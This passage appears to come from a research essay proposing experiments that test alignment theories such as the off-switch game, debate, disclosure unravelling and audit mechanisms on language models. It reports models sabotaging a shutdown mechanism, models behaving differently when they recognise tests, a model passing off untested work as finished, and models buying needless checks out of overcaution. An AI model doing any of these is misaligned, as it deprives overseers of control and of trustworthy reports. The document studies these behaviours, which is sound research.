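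The check is sensible, but it covers only strategies Bob had already come across. A new Bob, trained from scratch against a fixed Alice, might find a quite different way to win. Most of the other experiments report the judge's accuracy but not how much a debater could gain by changing strategy, which is the measure relevant to equilibrium.

Debate research also lacks tests of comparative predictions. According to the theory, prover-estimator debate should work well for stable arguments and reject unstable ones. An experimenter could write pairs of equally difficult questions that differ in stability and predict which ones the prover will win. Elasky and colleagues come closest to this with their rule that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, but they drew the rule from five pairings, so it needs a test on new ones.

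The choice of questions needs similar care. Carro and colleagues wrote their own, Jiang and colleagues kept only those on which the advisers disagreed, and Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics. Each choice is reasonable, but debate could easily look better or worse on other questions, as equilibrium theory did when different experimenters picked different games. If several teams drew questions at random from one large shared pool, they could at least find out whether their disagreements about debate come only from their choice of questions.

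## Turning another formal alignment model into an experiment

Debate is a procedure, so researchers could try it once language models could argue. Many other formal alignment models describe a general situation, which researchers have to turn into a specific task before they can test the model. The off-switch game is a good candidate because it has only two players and its prediction takes a few lines to calculate.

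### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. It would have this reason even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. The paper asks whether the reason would remain if the machine's objective were to give a certain person what they want, but the machine was unsure what that was.

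The machine has a plan and moves first. It can act, carrying out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, telling the person the plan and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. If the machine carries out the plan, both players receive the plan's value to the person. The person knows this value, but the machine knows only how probable each possible value is.

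Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes a mistake allows the good plans and stops the bad ones, so deferring is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, good plans go ahead with probability 1 − *q* and bad ones with probability *q*, and deferring is worth

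0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*

This is more than 2 as long as *q* is below 0.4. The machine's best guess, that the plan is good, is wrong 40% of the time, so here it should defer only to someone who is wrong less often. A person with a *q* of 0.45 does better than a coin toss, but the machine should still act rather than defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the machine useful information, so the machine doesn't need to be obedient to defer. A machine that is certain the plan is good has nothing to learn from that decision, so it should act if the person might make any mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion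 for several other kinds of human error.

The theory therefore doesn't recommend deferring to everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error uses the same logit formula that McKelvey and Palfrey used for players in games, so people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A fixed *q* is simpler, and an experimenter can set it exactly.

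### Designing the test

A language model would play the machine, and a computer program would play the person. The experimenter would truthfully tell the model that the program knows whether each plan is good but gives the wrong answer with probability *q*. This removes doubt about the other player, as the computer partner did in Duffy and colleagues' experiment. Human volunteers would also be paid in cash to play the machine's part, to check whether the instructions make sense.

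The payoffs would be points earned for the user, stated in the prompt for some models and used as the training reward for others. The values of *q* should lie on both sides of 0.4, but not too close to it, because a mistake there costs almost nothing:

| Person's error rate *q* | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Predicted choice | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Defer | 3 |
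| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Defer | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Defer | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | Act | 2 |

The error rate of 0.6 in the last row is odd, because someone guessing at random would be wrong only half the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, similarly criticise an earlier version of the game because its irrational person deliberately chooses the worse option. An experimenter who wants only realistic errors can stop at 0.5.

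A model that switches from deferring to acting at about 0.4 would agree with the theory, but it might be following a simpler rule. One rival, which we can call the accuracy rule, is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine's own best guess. Another is the fixed-threshold rule, under which each model has its own customary error rate at which it stops deferring, whatever the payoffs. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the game. If a good plan has probability *p* and is worth *G*, and a bad plan loses *L*, deferring beats acting when

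*q* < (1 − *p*)*L* / (*p*G + (1 − *p*)*L*)

Two changes are enough to give each rule a different pattern:

| Game | Off-switch theory | Accuracy rule | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 | The model's own value |
| A bad plan loses 5 instead of 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | No change |
| A plan is good 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 | No change |

At *q* = 0.3, for instance, halving the loss from a bad plan makes acting worth 4 and deferring worth 3.6. The theory therefore predicts that the model will stop deferring, while the accuracy rule predicts that it will keep deferring.

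Players would need many rounds of practice to learn which action earns more. At *q* = 0.3, deferring earns on average only one point more than acting, while single results range from −10 to 10. A player who saw only its own results would need about 560 rounds of each action before the difference stood out from chance (by two standard errors). If the experimenter also showed what the other action would have earned, about 180 rounds would be enough. The experimenter should choose the number of rounds in advance and draw the stories and payoffs at random.

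The test also needs a control with no person and no off switch, in which the experimenter offers the same two sets of outcomes as plain gambles. One gamble pays 10 with probability 0.6(1 − *q*), −10 with probability 0.4*q* and otherwise nothing. Suppose a model defers at *q* = 0.5. If it also picks the worse gamble, it has probably miscalculated or isn't trying to earn points, and the result is weak evidence about the off-switch theory. If it picks the better gamble, it seems to value deferring for its own sake. That would be a home-grown preference, like a responder's dislike of unfair offers, and a theorist could add it to the model's payoffs.

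A pass would mean that the model defers for the reason the theory gives, at least in this task. If its switching point moved only when the odds changed, the accuracy rule would explain its behavior better. If the switching point never moved, even though the model had chosen well between the gambles, the theory would have failed for that model.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to have varied the person's error rate in the off-switch game itself. The closest is *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or escalate it to a person. Each model was told how accurate the prediction was likely to be. The person was always right, but consulting them had a cost. If a wrong action costs four times as much as the person's time, acting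 costs 4 × (1 − accuracy) on average and escalating costs 1, so the model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%.

In the basic version, the researchers did not mention costs, so no single threshold was correct. All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano only at 91%. According to the fitted lines, two models still escalated more than half the time as accuracy approached 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

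They then told two models that an error cost four times as much as escalating. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | Costs stated, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 87% |

Without extended reasoning, Qwen behaved much as the fixed-threshold rule predicts. Fine-tuning it on worked calculations raised its score to nearly 100%, even on film recommendations, which were not among its training examples. But it had learned only the calculation, not how to judge its own uncertainty. When the researchers left out the statement of accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

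*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) used unreliable partners, as in the proposed test. Seven models worked through 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work or take over. The rules gave every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions optimally in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in between 57% and 82% of the scenarios.

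The models' mistakes were often on the side of caution. In 32 scenarios where checking was not worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice between the two histories in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of them. A test that only compared its choices between histories would therefore have missed that it bought too much protection.

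GPT-5.6 Sol would probably pass the proposed test easily if it were given the numbers. For models that strong, the task should hide the calculation in ordinary work, where the model has to learn the odds from experience.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained models instead of prompting them. In their extension of the off-switch game, an AI agent chooses at each step to proceed or ask, while its overseer chooses to trust it or check. Both lose points for unsafe actions and for the effort of asking and checking. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

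This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model when to ask. But the second copy played the "human", and checking a risky step after the agent had asked always led to a safe result. Varying that success rate, and training a new pair at each level, would bring the experiment close to the test of *q*.

The version with a known *q* should come first because it is easy to interpret. A version with human overseers should follow, because real people will not make errors at a fixed, announced rate. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained AI assistants to help simulated people build structures, and the assistants did worst when the simulated people they trained with were rational, with or without some noise.

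### Motives that the experimenter supplies

In the proposed test, the experimenter tells the model what to aim for and how uncertain to be. A pass would show how a model behaves when given that aim and level of uncertainty, but not that any system in use aims for what its users want or is uncertain what that is.

Induced values always have this limit, but it rarely troubled Smith, because he didn't need to find out whether people outside the laboratory want to buy cheaply and sell at a profit. In alignment, what the system wants is usually the main thing in doubt. The same limit applies to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which also supplied the goal in the prompt. It tested a different proposal, a way of rewriting any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept correction. Giving models the rewritten goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown.

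There is some evidence about models' motives without such instructions, and it does not fit the game well. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested 48 combinations of seven models and several kinds of trade-off. Only 8.3% showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 54.2% showed no detectable structure. The theory makes no prediction about choices that have no stable aim behind them. Benavoli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which several leading models of 2025 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Certainty about the goal could explain that, but so could a habit of completing tasks or a misreading of the instructions.

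An experimenter could measure one of the motives, the model's uncertainty, instead of supplying it. The model would see a realistic plan without being told the odds that it was good, and could earn a fixed number of points for the user by switching itself off. The experimenter would raise that number until the model preferred switching off to acting. If this happened at 2 points, the model would be behaving as if the plan had a 60% chance of being good, since 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 2 when *p* is 0.6. The theory would then predict that, with switching off worth nothing again, the model stops deferring when the user's error rate reaches 0.4. Mosteller and Nogee similarly used people's choices between gambles to predict their other choices. The experimenter would still supply the aim of earning points for the user.

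### Why silence should give the game away

Alignment researchers also want to know whether a system will reveal what it knows. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes theories of how people choose what information to reveal. One of these theories is about voluntary disclosure by someone who can prove a fact or stay silent but cannot lie. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces this theory to articles that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

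Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would do better to prove it.
2. Silence then means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with quality 3 prove it too.
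3. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 prove it.
4. Only quality 1 remains, and buyers should treat silence as a sign of the worst.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) concludes in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. The argument would be useful for AI systems that could prove facts about their own work, for example by releasing a complete record of the tests they ran. A reviewer would only need to assume the worst when a system withheld the record, rather than trust the system.

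*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played a simple game of this kind, and unravelling was incomplete. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, so they seem to have understood that silence would often work. If receivers treat silence as a sign of quality 2.5, a sender with quality 2 gains by saying nothing.

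An AI version would therefore first need to correct the receiver's mistakes, by giving human reviewers practice and feedback on what the sender had withheld. A test could miss this problem if it used only AI reviewers, or if every reviewer had already read the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the sender always has proof and that the receiver knows it. Suppose half of all sellers have no proof, whatever their quality. If the informed sellers with quality 1 or 2 also stay silent, the average quality among silent sellers is about 2.6. Sellers with quality 3 still gain by revealing it, but those with 1 or 2 do not, so unravelling stops there. An AI system often will not know whether its work has a flaw, so it may stay silent without hiding anything. An experimenter could vary the share of senders without proof and check whether concealment rises as predicted.

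### Choosing rules that make honesty pay

Both theories take the rules as given. Mechanism design starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rules that make it an equilibrium. Some researchers treat alignment this way, choosing rewards, penalties and audits so that a model does best by behaving well, whatever its character.

For example, suppose a coding model gains 2 points by passing off untested work as finished, but loses 8 if an auditor checks. If audits happen with probability *a*, the expected gain from cheating is 2(1 − *a*) − 8*a* = 2 − 10*a*, which is negative when *a* is above 0.2. This prediction looks as easy to test as the off-switch game.

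The prediction changes if the auditor is another player with its own incentives. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 20 for each cheat it catches, so auditing is worthwhile only if more than 5% of the work is dishonest. In equilibrium, the model cheats 5% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of the time, because each is indifferent between its two actions only at those rates. Raising the penalty from 8 to 18 halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves cheating at 5%.

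Few people would expect a harsher penalty to have no effect on cheating, so this is a good comparative prediction. It may well be wrong, because Ochs's matching-pennies players changed their play when their own prize changed. If models do the same, a harsher penalty would reduce cheating, and the designer would need something like the logit form to predict by how much.

### Where alignment differs from economics

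Economists could recruit the kind of player their theories described, but the AI systems that alignment researchers worry about most may not exist yet. UK AISI says that its best guesses about powerful systems combine extrapolation from current models with calculations of what an ideal or computationally limited player would do. Researchers can connect the two by testing successively more capable models. If the models' switching points move towards the theoretical values, the theory becomes a more reasonable guide to the next model. The evidence so far is mixed, since GPT-5.6 Sol was close to optimal but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found no consistent trend with size. More capable systems may also have moves that the game leaves out, such as talking the person into a bad decision, and experimenters can add these only once someone has thought of them.

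Models also change much faster than people. We can still learn something about today's students from an experiment on students in 1978, whereas a result about one model may be out of date within months. Even models from the same company can differ. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gave three Claude models the same studies and instructions, and how often they deferred to a human depended strongly on the model. The best response is to repeat the same test on each new model. Models cost little to test, and a researcher can put exact copies of one model in a hundred different conditions, which nobody can do with a person. A threshold measured on one model has to be measured again on its successor, so the result to carry from one generation to the next is the pattern across models, such as whether switching points move when the payoffs change.

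A player may also choose an action because of how it will look to the tester. Models sometimes recognise tests, and UK AISI notes that a system aware of being trained may want to avoid modification. In the off-switch game, a model that wanted to look safe would probably defer too much. In theory it should not defer at *q* = 0.5, so deferring there to look obedient would count as a mistake. The theorist can also add this motive to the payoffs. If looking obedient is worth *m* points to the model, deferring is worth 6 − 10*q* + *m*, and the switching point rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + *m*/10. An experimenter could make some tasks look more like tests than others and see whether the switching point moves. This would not catch a model that worked out what the experimenter expected and did it.

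Finally, the outcomes that matter most may be rare. An economist can usually learn enough from average behaviour, but a single failure by a powerful system might be too many. If a system makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without one, and the trials would have to resemble the situations the system would face in use.

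An experimenter can instead represent the rare disaster as a large loss in the payoffs. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so switching off is slightly better. Deferring to a person who is wrong with probability *q* is worth 9.9(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 0.497. The theory predicts that the machine will defer to almost anyone who is right more than half the time. Under the accuracy rule, it would defer only to a person who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A few hundred trials could show which rule a model follows, because the model has to choose in every trial, whether or not the disaster occurs. The experimenter would still have to show that the model treats a loss of 1,000 points as a hundred times worse than a loss of 10.

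Theory can't fill every gap here either. UK AISI cites a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. The employer's best contract pays the employee a fixed share of the output. But the proof assumes that the employee can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage, and alignment researchers can't make that assumption.

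The person's errors may also depend on how rare the bad plans are. Someone who has approved 99 harmless plans may approve the hundredth without reading it. If one plan in 100 is bad, a person who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but deferring to them is worth exactly as much as acting without asking, because they never stop a bad plan. An experiment with human overseers should therefore record their error rates on good and bad plans separately, and run long enough for boredom to affect those rates.
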